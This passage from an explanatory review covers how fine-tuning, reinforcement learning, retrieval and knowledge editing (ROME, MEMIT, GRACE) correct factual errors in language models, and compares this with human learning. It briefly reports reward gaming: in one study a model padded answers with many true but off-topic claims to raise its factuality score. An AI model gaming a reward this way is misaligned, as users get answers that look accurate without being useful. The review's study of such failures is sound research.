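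Tran, Wang and colleagues (2025) apply a similar idea to medical questions in *LEAF*. A fact-checking system labels the model's own answers, and the model trains on those labels through either SFT or preference pairs. They report that this improves performance without human labels. They also report a much larger improvement, 83% in factuality scores at a healthcare company, but for the complete system. That system includes a component that looks up documents and changes no weights, so the result is weak evidence about fine-tuning.

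### Rewarding answers as the model writes them

DPO normally uses a fixed set of pairs, which becomes outdated as the model changes. In online reinforcement learning, the model keeps writing new answers and the software keeps scoring them. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, applied this to long answers. For each prompt, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct writes four answers, each after some reasoning. Another model splits them into claims and checks these against Google results. The original checking software took about two minutes per answer, so the researchers rebuilt it to take less than five seconds. The reward for an answer is

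reward = F/(T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × J

F is the number of supported claims, T is the total number of claims, and J is 1 if a language model judges the answer better than one from the reference model, and 0 otherwise. The software then subtracts the average reward of the four answers from each answer's reward to get its "advantage". Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. Here is an invented group of answers with λ = 0 and μ = 0.1, the settings of the main experiment.

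| Answer | Supported claims | All claims | F/(T + 1) | J | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 20 | 0.48 | 0 | 0.48 | −0.24 |
| B | 16 | 20 | 0.76 | 1 | 0.86 | +0.15 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 0.83 | 0 | 0.83 | +0.12 |
| D | 18 | 30 | 0.58 | 1 | 0.68 | −0.03 |

Without the judge's 0.1, the short answer C would come first.

Chen's team also ran the closest thing to a direct comparison of copying and rewarding. For SFT, they took about 3,000 prompts, sampled ten answers to each, and trained the model to copy the one with the highest share of supported claims. They then continued training with either DPO or reinforcement learning on about 4,000 other prompts. The table shows averages over six test sets. The last column shows how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

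| Model | Supported-claim rate | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| SFT on its own truest answers | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| SFT, then DPO | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

Training the model to copy true answers (SFT) improved its accuracy but made its answers less detailed. DPO and reinforcement learning both raised accuracy further and restored the lost detail, but they also used more training and more prompts, so another round of SFT might have closed some of the gap. The two methods reached almost the same accuracy and differed mainly in how useful their answers were. Much of that difference came from the judge's term in the reinforcement learning reward, which had no equivalent in the DPO pairs. Without that term, GPT-4o preferred the reinforcement learning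 answers only 43.5% of the time.

No humans checked these results. The researchers checked claims with different models in training and testing, but both checks followed the same general procedure, so the trained model may partly have learned what that procedure accepts.

Another option is to reward the reasoning as well. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) describes a reward that adds the average factuality of the reasoning steps to a score for the final answer. This gives the model more feedback than a single score for the final answer, and it would lower the reward for a right answer reached through false statements.

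### Higher scores without more knowledge

A factuality reward is easy to game. In early experiments, Chen and colleagues asked a model who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney, offered to explain immigration law, and then listed many true statements about it. Rewarding detail made such digressions worse. With rewards for accuracy and detail but no judge, the supported-claim rate reached 74.5%, the highest in the study, but GPT-4o preferred the answers only 36.9% of the time.

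The score for a refusal depends on a small detail of the formula. A refusal contains no claims, so the first term gives it 0/(0 + 1) = 0 points, while an answer with one true claim out of 20 earns about 0.05. On that term alone, guessing always scores at least as well as refusing. The version of FActScore that Becker and colleagues use would have the opposite effect if it were the reward.

Most reinforcement learning for reasoning rewards only correct solutions, so a model is never rewarded for refusing to answer. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights on competition mathematics. They then tested the models on problems that lacked necessary information, with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if appropriate. Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct refused 30% of one set of these problems before the training and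 8% afterwards. The other three models also refused less often.

The researchers then replaced a tenth of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded "I don't know" on those. The same model refused 85% of the unanswerable problems, and its accuracy on school arithmetic fell from 90% to 85%. It also refused 99% of a set of unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens are located, compared with 9% after ordinary training. The smallest model refused only 35% of these questions.

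That transfer to factual questions may be weaker than it looks. All the answerable test questions were mathematical, so nobody measured how many ordinary factual questions the models now refused unnecessarily. Questions without an answer also differ from questions whose answer the model doesn't know, such as "Where is Benedict located?", which give no sign that anything is missing.

### What the Olmo 3 checkpoints show

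The developers of Olmo 3 published copies of the model after each of the three stages of post-training, so researchers can follow one model through all of them. Becker and colleagues tested the 7-billion-weight Instruct version on the same 500 biographies they used for their own models, and on WildHalu, the broader set of people and things. The numbers of unsupported claims are calculated from the other columns.

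| Checkpoint | Refusals (biographies) | Supported claims (biographies) | Unsupported claims (biographies) | Supported-claim rate (biographies) | Supported-claim rate (WildHalu) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 9 | 4,638 | about 10,500 | 30.7% | 77.9% |
| After DPO | 200 | 5,230 | about 6,200 | 45.7% | 76.6% |
| After reinforcement learning | 229 | 4,860 | about 4,500 | 51.8% | 78.5% |

Refusals account for much of the improvement on biographies, but they can't explain all of it. After SFT, the model wrote 4,638 supported claims about 491 people. After DPO, it described only 300 people but wrote 5,230 supported claims, so it must have written more about those 300 than it had after SFT. On WildHalu, where it refused at most 29 of 500 prompts, accuracy hardly changed.

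The sequence can't prove that preference training or reinforcement learning caused the gains, because each stage used different data and built on the one before, and no version of the model received the same amount of additional SFT. Even if a stage did cause a gain, its prompts or its examples of refusals might matter more than its loss function. The reinforcement learning stage didn't reduce refusals on biographies, contrary to what one might expect from the mathematics experiments. The model's PopQA score fell in the same stage, so the biography results don't show a general improvement in factual accuracy.

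Careful copying could achieve similar gains. Becker's team applied Recall Rewrite, which uses only SFT, to the same base model. The resulting model had a supported-claim rate of 47.3% on biographies with 120 refusals, slightly better than the DPO checkpoint, which had 200 refusals, but it made fewer supported claims in total (3,730). On WildHalu it reached 82.7%, higher than any of the three checkpoints.

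### Why training on a model's own samples forgets less

Training on rewarded samples may also do less damage to what the model already knows. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) trained Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct on mathematics, science questions and software tool use, with dozens of settings for both SFT and reinforcement learning. When the two methods reached similar scores on the new task, SFT had lowered the model's scores on unrelated tests much more than reinforcement learning, which left them almost unchanged.

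The researchers then tested two possible reasons why reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than SFT: it trains on the model's own answers, and it makes wrong answers less likely. A version that trained only on the model's own correct answers caused about as little forgetting as full reinforcement learning. A preference method that used right and wrong answers from other sources caused about as much forgetting as SFT. So reinforcement learning probably protects old knowledge because it trains on the model's own answers, not because it penalizes wrong ones.

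Their explanation is that training a model on its own answers changes it less. Suppose a model gives "Punta Gorda" a probability of 0.20, "The capital is Punta Gorda" 0.05 and wrong answers 0.75. Rewarding every right answer keeps the two right wordings in their original ratio of four to one, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new probabilities from the old is log(1/0.25), or 1.39. If every SFT record uses the longer wording, training pushes the probability of that wording close to 1, and the divergence is about log(1/0.05), or 3.00. The researchers prove, for a simplified case, that reinforcement learning ends at the solution with the smallest divergence.

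To test whether divergence predicts forgetting, the researchers trained a small image network to sort handwritten digits into odd and even, and measured how much it forgot about pictures of clothing. Divergence on the new task accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, while various measures of change in the weights accounted for 34% to 58%. In the language models, divergence accounted for 71%. These figures use the divergence in the opposite direction, which predicted forgetting slightly better. SFT wasn't inherently worse, since the image network forgot even less with SFT than with reinforcement learning when it was given the labels that needed the smallest change.

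None of these tasks taught new facts, and the advantage may not carry over to tasks that do. A short fact often has one right answer in one natural wording. In that case, reinforcement learning can't find a solution closer to the original model, because any method that makes the answer nearly certain must move the model the same distance, log(1/p), where p is the answer's original probability. That distance is 1.2 when p is 0.3 and 6.9 when p is 0.001.

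Reinforcement learning would also rarely teach a model an unknown fact. If the right answer has a probability of 0.001, a group of four samples contains it about 0.4% of the time. When all four are wrong and earn the same reward, their advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from them. Some of the protection may therefore come from not learning the facts that Gekhman's team found harmful to learn.

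Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) offer a way around this in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*. A copy of the model that has an example of the right answer in its prompt teaches a copy that doesn't. Unlike the frozen teacher that Kaplan and colleagues used to preserve old answers, this teacher can also pass on new ones. With the Benedict record in its prompt, it could give "Hubbard County" a high probability, which the model would never have done without the record. Shenfeld's team report that models trained this way learned more than those trained with SFT and forgot substantially less, on both knowledge and skill tasks.

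Training a model on its own answers seems to work better than having it copy a teacher's. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) compared the two approaches on a coding benchmark. Supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's successful solutions taught the task less well and caused more forgetting.

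## When is retrieval or direct editing a better repair?

Every repair discussed so far involves further training, and each training step changes weights that other facts share. Retrieval avoids this by leaving the weights alone and putting the right answer in the prompt. Knowledge editing calculates a small change to the weights, meant to replace one answer and leave the others as they were. For wrong facts, the evidence mostly favors retrieval. Editing can work for a single fact, but current methods break down after a few hundred edits.

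### How a document overrides the weights

A retrieval system splits a collection of documents into short passages. A separate embedding model turns each passage into a vector. When a user asks "Where is Benedict located?", the system turns the question into a vector too, finds the K passages whose vectors have the highest dot product with it, and adds their text to the prompt:

prompt = passage 1 + … + passage K + question

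If a retrieved passage places Benedict in Hubbard County, the model's attention layers can carry those words forward to the answer, and the probability of "Hubbard County" may rise from almost zero to nearly one. The weights don't change, so the model's old answer, Louisiana, returns if the passage is missing. But retrieval can't make the model forget what it learned in training, and a developer can undo a mistaken correction by changing a document. OpenAI's developer documentation has compared retrieval to taking an exam with open notes, and fine-tuning to studying for it beforehand.

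### Retrieval against fine-tuning

In *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?*, Ovadia, Brief and colleagues (2023) gave three models, each with 7 billion weights, the same Wikipedia text either by training them further on it up to five times or by retrieving up to five passages for each question. One test had 910 multiple-choice questions about events in the United States between August and November 2023, after the models' training data ended. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Random guessing would score 25%.

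| Method | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 7B | Orca 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 48.1 | 35.3 | 45.6 |
| Fine-tuned on the articles | 50.4 | 21.9 | 51.1 |
| Fine-tuned on the articles in many paraphrases | 58.8 | 39.2 | 56.6 |
| Original model with retrieval | 87.5 | 58.5 | 87.6 |
| Fine-tuned on paraphrases, with retrieval | 83.0 | 52.0 | 82.6 |

Accuracy kept rising with more paraphrases of each passage, up to ten. But retrieval did far better, and fine-tuning the model first made retrieval less effective.

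They also tested five subjects from the MMLU exam, such as anatomy and prehistory, which the models had probably met in pretraining. Retrieval beat fine-tuning in 28 of the 30 comparisons, usually by a smaller margin. In anatomy, for example, Mistral scored 55.6% with neither method, 57.0% after fine-tuning and 68.1% with retrieval.

The test on recent events especially favored retrieval because GPT-4 wrote each question from a passage in the collection. The models are also old, and Ovadia and colleagues trained them on plain documents instead of corrected answers. *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (2026) adds supervised fine-tuning to the comparison. It warns that a model may score higher after such training because it learned the answer format or a shortcut, which makes it hard to tell how many facts it learned.

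In the Active Reading experiments, heavily trained models did as well on Wikipedia questions as models given the right document in the prompt, but not on questions about company filings.

Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025) made a much larger comparison in *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*. They compared pairs of monthly or twice-monthly copies of Wikidata and turned the changes into a set of 506,035 questions and answers called WikiBigEdit. They then updated five models, each with 7 or 8 billion weights, in eight batches covering February to July 2024. For retrieval, they stored the questions and answers and looked up the two most similar entries for each test question.

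Retrieval did better than both fine-tuning and knowledge editing. It was nearly perfect on the stored questions, and scored 78.6% on reworded versions and 66.2% on versions written in the voice of a character, such as a pirate or a detective. It at most doubled the time taken to answer.

### When retrieval fails

*Generation-Augmented Generation* (2026) lists several ways retrieval can fail: splitting documents into passages scatters the evidence, the top K results may leave some of it out, and a model may overlook or misread the relevant lines in a long prompt. There is also no reliable rule for choosing K. Ovadia's team tried every value from 1 to 5 and found none that worked best across models or subjects.

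If the search returns a wrong passage, the model will often repeat it. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026), a review, describes retrieval as the default for companies whose models answer questions about private documents, and notes that it moves the reliability problem from the model to the search. Models also sometimes ignore a correct passage. *FineTuneBench* (2024) cites evidence that they don't reliably follow supplied information, especially when it conflicts with what they learned in pretraining. A correction usually creates this conflict, so a developer should test both that the search finds the document and that the model follows it.

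Questions that combine two facts are harder still. For example, WikiBigEdit includes the facts that podcasts are named after the iPod and that Apple makes the iPod. The question "Who makes the product that podcasts are named after?" doesn't mention the iPod, so a search for similar text is unlikely to find the second fact. Thede and colleagues found that their system retrieved both facts for only 10% of such questions. Even with both facts in the prompt, the models mostly failed to combine them. These were small models without reasoning training, and the system searched only once. A model that can search again after finding "iPod" should do better.

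The store also became harder to search as it grew. Accuracy on reworded questions from earlier batches fell with each new batch, although no weights had changed. The researchers attribute this to irrelevant entries crowding the search. *Generation-Augmented Generation* and *RING* (2026) try to avoid such problems by supplying new knowledge without an external search. *Generation-Augmented Generation* passes the knowledge to a frozen model as internal vectors instead of text.

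### How ROME edits one fact

The best-known editing method is Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They first looked for the part of GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, that recalls a fact. They ran the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", where the right answer is "Seattle", and saved all its activations. They then ran it again with random noise added to the vectors for "Space Needle", which usually stopped it from predicting the right answer. Finally, they repeated the noisy run many times, restoring one saved activation each time, to see which ones made the model predict "Seattle" again.

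Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one activation in a middle layer, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of this effect came from the feed-forward layers. The researchers concluded that these layers store facts as an associative memory, in which a matrix W maps a key for the subject to a value that encodes facts about it.

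To change a fact, ROME takes three steps:

1. It finds the subject's key, k*. The software runs the model on the subject's name after about 50 short random texts and averages the activations at the last token of the name.
2. It finds a new value, v*. The software searches for a vector that makes the new answer probable when it replaces the layer's output. A penalty keeps the model's continuations of "[subject] is a" close to what they were, so that the Space Needle remains a tower.
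3. It changes W so that k* now produces v*, and disturbs the other keys as little as possible.

The third step needs no training, because the best change has an exact formula:

W′ = W + Λ (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

The numerator of Λ is the gap between the value the model should produce and the one it produces now. C, estimated from Wikipedia text, describes which directions keys usually point in. The change is a rank-one matrix, meaning one column multiplied by one row.

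An invented example with two-dimensional keys shows what C does. Suppose the new subject's key is (0.6, 0.8) and an old subject's key is (1, 0). An ordinary gradient step on W would shift the old subject's value by 60% as much as the new subject's, because the dot product of the two keys is 0.6. Now suppose keys point in the first direction much more often, so that C is diagonal with entries 9 and 1. ROME's update then uses C⁻¹k*, about (0.07, 0.8), which lies mostly in the direction that other facts use least, so the old subject's value shifts by only about 10% as much as the new subject's.

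Meng and colleagues tested this by inserting false facts, such as that the physicist Pierre Curie worked in medicine. The table shows how often the false answer became more probable than the true one on reworded prompts, and how often the true answer remained more probable on prompts about similar subjects. Each edit started from the original model.

| Method (GPT-2 XL) | Reworded prompts, new answer ahead (%) | Similar subjects, true answer ahead (%) |
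|---|---|---|
| No edit | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning one layer, with a limit on the change | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| ROME | 96.4 | 75.4 |

ROME was the only method that did well on both. But it edits a fact in only one direction, so the reverse statement needs its own edit. The edited model also generated false details to fit its new fact, such as that Pierre Curie was known for inventing the first vaccine. Meng and colleagues intended ROME for studying how models store facts, and say it isn't practical for large-scale use.

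### Editing facts the model really got wrong

Many editing tests include questions the model could already answer. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?* that Llama 2 7B got between 37% and 61% right on three common tests before any edit. They built a new test, HalluEditBench, from questions that each model had answered wrongly, with about 2,000 questions each for Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B.

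They compared seven methods. Three were forms of fine-tuning: LoRA and two methods that train a single feed-forward layer, FT-L and FT-M. FT-L limits how far the weights can move, while FT-M computes the loss on the answer's tokens, as ordinary SFT does. ROME and its successor MEMIT calculate new weights, with MEMIT spreading the edits over several layers. GRACE keeps corrections in a separate lookup table, and in-context editing (ICE) puts the new fact in the prompt.

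Llama 3, for example, named "Pierrepont Hill" as the highest point of Trinidad and Tobago. The right answer is El Cerro del Aripo. The table shows the kinds of question used to test such a correction and the methods' overall results.

| Measure | Example | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | What is the highest point of Trinidad and Tobago? | GRACE and ICE did best, generally followed by LoRA, ROME, MEMIT, FT-M and FT-L. FT-M corrected only about 60% of the errors on two models. |
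| Generalization | Which country has El Cerro del Aripo as its highest point? | Only ICE helped much. GRACE scored below the unedited model on every question type, and FT-L and LoRA did on some. |
| Portability | In which mountain range is the highest point of Trinidad and Tobago? | ICE helped slightly at best. The other methods mostly scored below the unedited model. |
| Locality | What is the capital of Trinidad and Tobago? | FT-M and ICE changed the fewest other answers. On Llama 3 and Mistral, every other method left fewer than 40% of them unchanged. |
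| Robustness | Your answer is wrong. Is El Cerro del Aripo the highest point? | ICE and GRACE gave way easily. ROME and MEMIT held up well on Llama 3 and Mistral, but no method did on Llama 2. |

Fine-tuning was thus competitive with direct editing. LoRA corrected more errors than ROME, and FT-M did less damage to other answers about the same subject. The locality score may exaggerate the harm because it counts any changed answer as damage, even if the old answer was wrong. Still, a method that changes more than 60% of the answers to unrelated questions is imprecise.

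ICE amounts to retrieval with a perfect search, and it had the best overall results. It was weak when the model was challenged, and Slocum's team saw the same weakness in a model that had only read a claim in its instructions. Huang and colleagues also cite later research that casts doubt on the first stage of ROME, which traces where a model recalls a fact. That research found that the tracing does not show which layer is best to edit.

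### Tests that flatter editing methods

Published success rates for editing are often close to 100%. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, found that much of this comes from how researchers score the answers. One of their test questions asks whom the photographer Grete Stern married, and the answer is Horacio Coppola. The usual test makes this easier in four ways:

- It asks the question in exactly the words used for the edit, with no other text in the prompt.
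- It supplies the right earlier tokens as the model answers. If the model begins with a wrong first name, the test replaces it with "Horacio" and asks for the next token. Engineers call this teacher forcing.
- It cuts the answer off at the length of the right one, so anything false that follows doesn't count.
- It gives partial credit for each matching token.

The researchers instead let the model write a complete answer after some instructions, and had another language model judge the answer. They used questions the unedited model had got wrong and made each edit on a fresh copy of that model. The table shows the success rates for Llama 2 7B on the same questions under both kinds of test.

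| Method | Usual test (%) | Realistic test (%) |
|---|---|---|
| FT-M (fine-tuning) | 100.0 | 61.1 |
| ROME | 95.5 | 58.5 |
| MEMIT | 92.9 | 55.2 |
| MEND | 94.2 | 33.3 |
| WISE | 99.8 | 21.6 |
| GRACE | 98.3 | 1.2 |

The six methods averaged 38.5%. ROME did better than FT-M on Llama 3, with 69.1% against 56.0%, so neither method is always ahead.

GRACE, which had the highest efficacy in HalluEditBench, almost never succeeded here. Models edited with it often gave the right answer and then added something false. It was also sensitive to extra text in the prompt, which would limit its use in real conversations. Adding context before the question cut its score on Llama 3 from 99.8% to 41.2%, even with the other three advantages in place.

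### Thousands of edits

A developer rarely has just one error to fix. When Yang's team applied edits one after another to the same model, the average success rate fell to about 10% after 1,000 edits.

Thede's team saw the same thing with WikiBigEdit. ROME, MEMIT and an improved version of ROME collapsed within the first few hundred edits. WISE, which stores its edits in separate copies of some weights, avoided a collapse but fell back to the unedited model's accuracy within 10,000 edits. One reason for the collapse may be that ROME's formula protects the keys that are common in Wikipedia text, but each edit still shifts other values a little, and hundreds of small shifts can add up.

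Fine-tuning with LoRA lasted much longer. It did well for roughly the first 100,000 updates, then declined until the model was no better than before the updates, and on some measures worse. Model merging, which here meant blending the adapter's weights with the earlier ones after each batch, gave more stable results. It learned less at first but overtook plain LoRA after about 100,000 updates, caused little forgetting, and even improved some answers from earlier batches. Retrieval was still more accurate on everything except questions that combine facts, where no method helped much.

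### Training only the weights a fact needs

Sparse memory fine-tuning is a compromise between editing and ordinary fine-tuning. Jessy Lin and colleagues proposed it in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025). It needs a model with memory layers, which hold a very large table of small vectors and use only a few of them for each token. The method uses the usual loss but trains only the vectors that a new fact activates strongly and ordinary pretraining text rarely activates.

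If new facts damage old ones by changing weights they share, sparse memory fine-tuning should reduce the damage, and it did. After the model learned a set of new facts, its score on Natural Questions, a separate set of factual questions, fell by 89% with full fine-tuning and 71% with LoRA. With sparse memory fine-tuning, it fell by 11%, and the model learned the new facts equally well. The main drawback is that most existing models have no memory layers, so a developer would have to add and train them first.

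### What developers publish about errors

Developers publish some figures on factual errors, but mostly as improvements over an earlier model. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026, it reported that the model hallucinated about 27% less than its predecessor with web search, and about 20% less without it, on questions in fields such as medicine, law and finance. On conversations that users had flagged for factual errors, the reductions were about 23% with search and 10% without. OpenAI described these conversations as a test and did not say whether it also trains on them.

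Comparing two releases of a model doesn't show what fine-tuning on corrections achieves, because the developer may have changed the pretraining data, the reinforcement learning, the search system and the model's willingness to decline all at once. Declining more often can by itself greatly reduce the number of wrong answers. In 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5 Thinking Mini answered 26% of SimpleQA questions incorrectly, compared with 75% for the older o4-mini. But it also answered slightly fewer correctly (22%, compared with 24%), and it declined about half the questions.

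Flagged conversations are also a biased test because they are ones in which an earlier model did badly. A new model is likely to look better on them even if it is no more accurate overall. To isolate the effect of corrections, a developer would have to train two copies of the same model, one with the corrections and one with other data of the same kind and amount, and test both with search switched off.

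### Matching the repair to the error

The controlled experiments are a better guide, although most of them used small models. For each kind of error, they favor the following repairs.

| Problem | Repair the evidence favors | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| One wrong fact | Put the right fact in the prompt, through retrieval or standing instructions. If that isn't possible, edit or fine-tune the weights and then test related questions. | The model may ignore the document or give way when a user objects. |
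| Many wrong facts | Retrieval. If the facts must be in the weights, train on varied restatements mixed with general text, and consider model merging for repeated updates. | Retrieval struggles with questions that combine facts, and training can still damage old ones. |
| Facts that change | Retrieval, because replacing a document updates the answer. | Someone has to keep the documents current. |
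| A wrong habit of answering, such as guessing | Fine-tuning, especially preference training or reinforcement learning on the model's own answers, with examples of when to decline. | The model may decline questions it could have answered. |

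## Where does the comparison with human education fail?

Several well-known explanations of how language models learn compare training to human education. These comparisons describe the stages of training fairly well, but they are a poor guide to what happens when someone corrects a single fact. Fine-tuning on corrections looks like an obvious repair partly because it resembles teaching, where a corrected student usually does better next time without forgetting unrelated facts.

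### A trainee, a textbook and an exam

Triantafyllopoulos, Terhorst and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models for mental health*, ask their readers to imagine someone who wants to become a psychotherapist. Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, uses a textbook instead. "We have to take the LLMs to school", he wrote in a 2025 post. The two comparisons match the stages of training like this:

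| Stage of training | Becoming a psychotherapist | Using a textbook |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Learning the language | Reading the explanations |
| Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) | Studying therapy techniques through examples and instructions | Studying problems with worked solutions |
| Reinforcement learning | Improving through experience and supervision | Practising on problems that come with only a final answer |

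The psychotherapist comparison correctly places general learning before specialised learning. But the trainee learns only a language in the first step, while a pretrained model has already processed textbooks and case reports about therapy. The model therefore learns most of its facts before fine-tuning begins. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues also warn that, because the learning is statistical, a model may fail to reproduce even answers it was trained on.

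The textbook comparison is closer to how training works, especially for mathematics, where a student can reuse the method in a worked solution. A correction to an isolated fact, such as the record that pairs "Where is Benedict located?" with "Hubbard County", is more like a line from the answer key because it has no method to reuse.

In his 2025 lecture *Deep Dive into LLMs like ChatGPT*, Karpathy points out that people who write solutions for a model can't tell which steps will be easy for it and may include knowledge it lacks. Textbook writers have the same problem with students, but a student can look up an unfamiliar fact or ask about it. Gekhman and colleagues found that fine-tuning on short answers containing unfamiliar facts can damage a model's existing knowledge.

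OpenAI's *Question answering using embeddings-based search*, a guide for developers, compares teaching a model facts through fine-tuning to studying for an exam a week away, and retrieval to taking an exam with open notes. In this comparison, a fine-tuned model may "forget details, or misremember facts it never read". The guide generally advises against fine-tuning as a way to teach knowledge, and the experiments that compare it with retrieval mostly support that advice. The comparison leaves out the damage to the model's knowledge of other facts, whereas students who cram for a geography exam don't usually fail history because of it.

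### Noticing the mistake

People are most likely to correct the errors they were most confident about, which psychologists call the hypercorrection effect. Butterfield and Metcalfe found this in 2001 by having volunteers answer general-knowledge questions, rate their confidence, see the right answers and take the test again. The researchers had expected the opposite, because a strongly held wrong answer should interfere with learning the right one.

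Metcalfe gave Scientific American an example of a low-confidence error. Someone who guesses that heated amethyst turns blue is unlikely to remember being told that it turns yellow. Fazio replicated the effect in *Understanding the Hypercorrection Effect* (2010), and found that delaying feedback did not weaken it and that trick questions did not explain it.

Surprise seems to be part of the reason. In *The correction of errors committed with high confidence* (2006), Butterfield and Metcalfe had volunteers listen for faint tones while reading the corrections. The volunteers missed more tones when reading corrections to confident errors, which suggests that those corrections took more of their attention.

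Another reason is that people often half-know the right answer. Metcalfe and Finn tested this in *People's hypercorrection of high-confidence errors* (2011). After being told that an answer was wrong, people were more likely to find the right one on a second try if they had been confident in their error. This resembles the finding that MaybeKnown facts make the best training examples for a model, since in both cases the correction strengthens an answer that is already partly there.

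An SFT target contains no signal that the model was confident and wrong, although the size of the update depends on the error. In an invented example, a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.01. In one case it gives the remaining 0.99 to Louisiana, and in the other it spreads the 0.99 evenly over 99 wrong places. Each training step adjusts the scores directly, with a step size of 1.

| Probability of the right answer | One confident wrong answer | 99 equally likely wrong answers |
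|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| After one step | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| After three steps | 0.65 | 0.16 |

In both cases, the first step raises the right answer's score by 0.99. In the confident case, it also lowers Louisiana's score by 0.99, while in the scattered case it lowers the score of each of the 99 places by only 0.01. The standard loss therefore produces a small hypercorrection effect of its own, at least by this measure. But if the model always gives its most probable answer, it corrects the scattered error sooner, after one step rather than three.

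In a real model, these updates go through weights that other facts share, and correcting a confident error can be costly. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) names "confident conflicts" as a primary source of forgetting. These are tokens where the model is nearly certain of one continuation and the training target is another. The paper identifies them by combining a low probability for the target with low entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probabilities:

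H = −Σ p(i) log p(i)

In the invented example, the entropy H is about 0.06 in the confident case and 4.6 in the scattered one. The proposed remedy adjusts each token's loss according to its entropy, so that the model learns less when the training text conflicts with a confident prediction. A teacher who did the same would spend the least effort on confident errors, which are the ones people correct best.

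### How often a fact has to come up

Students often need to see a correction only once. In an experiment by Metcalfe and Eich (2019, *Memory and truth*), 29 Columbia University students saw each correction for two seconds. They later recalled 58% of the right answers to questions they had got wrong. By contrast, Gekhman and colleagues' model needed many passes over the training file to learn facts that were new to it.

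The comparison makes the students look somewhat better at learning from corrections than they are, because they were tested in the same session as the corrections and probably half-knew many of the answers. People also forget corrections. Butler, Fazio and Marsh, in *The hypercorrection effect persists over a week, but high-confidence errors return* (2011), found that after a week people still corrected confident errors best, but when a correction failed, a confident error was more likely to come back than an unsure one.

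The gap in total training data is much larger. The organisers of BabyLM, a competition to train language models on small amounts of text, estimate that children encounter fewer than 100 million words by about age 13. The smaller Olmo 3 model was pretrained on 5.9 trillion tokens, or very roughly 4.4 trillion words, which is more than 40,000 times as many.

That ratio overstates how badly models learn, because a child also learns by seeing, touching and talking to people, and a 13-year-old knows far fewer facts than Olmo 3. The best BabyLM entries of 2023 did well on tests of grammar and language understanding after training on 100 million words or fewer. Models may be able to learn a language from much less text than they use now, but a small collection may not contain an obscure fact.

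For corrections, exposures per fact are a better measure than total words for comparing people with models. Chang and colleagues found that a model gains a little from each exposure and loses part of that gain before the next. A person who hears that Benedict is in Hubbard County can connect it with a map or a holiday, giving them several ways to recall it later. A model fine-tuned on one short record gets only the link between the record's question and its answer.

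### New lessons and old ones

Teachers rarely worry that a lesson on Greek towns will make pupils forget Italian ones, but training early neural networks on new material could make them forget what they had already learned. In *Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks* (1989), McCloskey and Cohen trained a small network on 17 addition problems involving a one, such as 4 + 1, until it got them all right. When they then trained it on 17 problems involving a two, it learned those but forgot the earlier ones. Early in the new training, it even had trouble with 2 + 1, which was in both sets.

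People suffer from interference too. In a 1959 experiment by Barnes and Underwood, volunteers learned a list of pairs and then a second list that paired the same cues with new answers. After learning the second list well, they could still recall about half of the first. When McCloskey and Cohen trained a network on a similar task, it produced almost none of the first list's answers.

Large language models forget less completely than that network did. In the worst case that Gekhman and colleagues measured, the model lost about 40% of its best-known answers, close to the loss among Barnes and Underwood's volunteers. But the volunteers faced an especially hard test, because they had to learn a new answer to every old cue, while the people and places in the model's training file didn't appear in the test questions. Similar material causes more confusion in people too, so the overlap that Kaplan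 and colleagues describe isn't unique to models, though in models it seems to extend to less similar material.

McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly proposed a reason for the brain's advantage in *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex* (1995). In their theory, the hippocampus stores new experiences quickly and keeps them separate, while the neocortex learns slowly and finds what many experiences have in common. The hippocampus replays new memories to the neocortex over days or longer, mixed with other experience, so that the neocortex learns them gradually.

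In one experiment, researchers took a network that had learned about plants, birds and fish and taught it about the penguin, a bird that swims and doesn't fly. When they trained it only on the penguin, it learned quickly but began to get other animals wrong. Mixing the penguin with the earlier examples slowed the learning but did very little damage to what the network already knew.

Fine-tuning only on corrections is like training the network only on penguins. The language model has nothing like a hippocampus to hold the new facts while its weights change slowly. A document in the prompt can hold them temporarily, but nothing transfers them into the weights afterwards. In an October 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Karpathy described this transfer as a missing stage. He suggested that people turn the day's events into lasting memories during sleep, whereas a model starts each new conversation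 from the same point.

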